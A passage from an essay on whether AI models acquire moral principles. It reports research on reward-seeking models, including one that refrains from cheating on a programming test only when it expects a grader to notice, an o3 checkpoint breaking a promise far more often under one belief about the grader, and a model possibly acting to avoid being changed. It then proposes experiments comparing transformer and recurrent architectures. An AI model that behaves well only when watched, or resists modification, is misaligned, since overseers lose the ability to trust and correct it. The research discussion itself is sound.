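Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business, not because it is his duty. Meinke (2026) gives a similar example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, about a model that could cheat on a programming test but decides not to because it thinks a grader would notice. The model behaves as its designers intended, but it would have cheated if it had expected to get away with it.

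Seeking reward isn't a moral principle in the usual sense, because what it requires depends entirely on the grader. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time under one belief about the grader and 87% under the other. If it had been committed to honesty, its belief about the grader should have made little difference. The same disposition could make a model act like a utilitarian if the grader rewarded the greatest total welfare, and the model would pursue a goal unrelated to morality if the grader rewarded that instead.

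Nothing in the experiment shows that o3 thought it was right to please its grader, in the way that a monk who has taken a vow thinks it is right to obey. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whatever its reason. Such a model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being changed so that it can pursue some other goal later. In the second case, we would need to know that goal before we could say anything about the model's ethics.

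The disposition still matters morally because it can override the principles developers try to teach. It is also the best evidence so far that a way of learning can push models in a direction nobody chose. But the push is toward a strategy for getting reward, and that strategy doesn't determine what is worth protecting or avoiding.

### The missing experiment

These studies change a model's training or its internal activity. None trains different architectures on the same data. Yu and colleagues found the same five moral directions in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only some of its parts, but that model also differed from the others in size and training. *The Morality of Probability* (O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral preferences of leading AI systems, but commercial systems differ in data and post-training as well as architecture.

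Researchers could test this directly by training two designs on identical text and then post-training them in the same way. One could be a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the other a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They would need several copies of each, starting from different random weights. Suppose three transformers approve of pushing the man in 20%, 28% and 35% of cases, and three recurrent networks in 24%, 31% and 38%. The averages differ by about 3 points, but copies of the same design differ by up to 15, so this would be no evidence that the design matters.

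The researchers would then repeat the training on text without human moral writing. Filtering out that writing would be difficult, because moral views turn up in fairy tales, court reports and restaurant reviews. The method of Yu and colleagues could help check the filter. If the trained network still had a clear direction for care, some moral writing had probably got through. Post-training would have to avoid moral judgments too, for example by rewarding only correct solutions to puzzles.

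A model that had never read about promises couldn't answer questions about breaking them, so the researchers would have to test its behavior instead. They could put it in a simulated world where it can share food with other agents or take theirs.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The two designs lean different ways after the same training | The kind of computation affects moral leanings |
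| Both lean the same way, but only when the text includes moral writing | The leaning comes from the text |
| Both lean the same way with or without moral writing | The leaning comes from something else they share, such as the learning method or the simulated world |

If both designs learned to share food even without moral writing, the researchers would next need to change the simulated world. Agents that took food may have lost it when others retaliated. If the models stopped sharing once retaliation stopped, they had only learned which behavior got them more food.

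Researchers could afford to run the experiment on small networks, but the results might not settle the question for people who think only very good reasoners would converge on one morality. To test that view, researchers would have to train a network that could examine its own goals, and it isn't clear that anyone could do that with text that never discusses what is worth doing.
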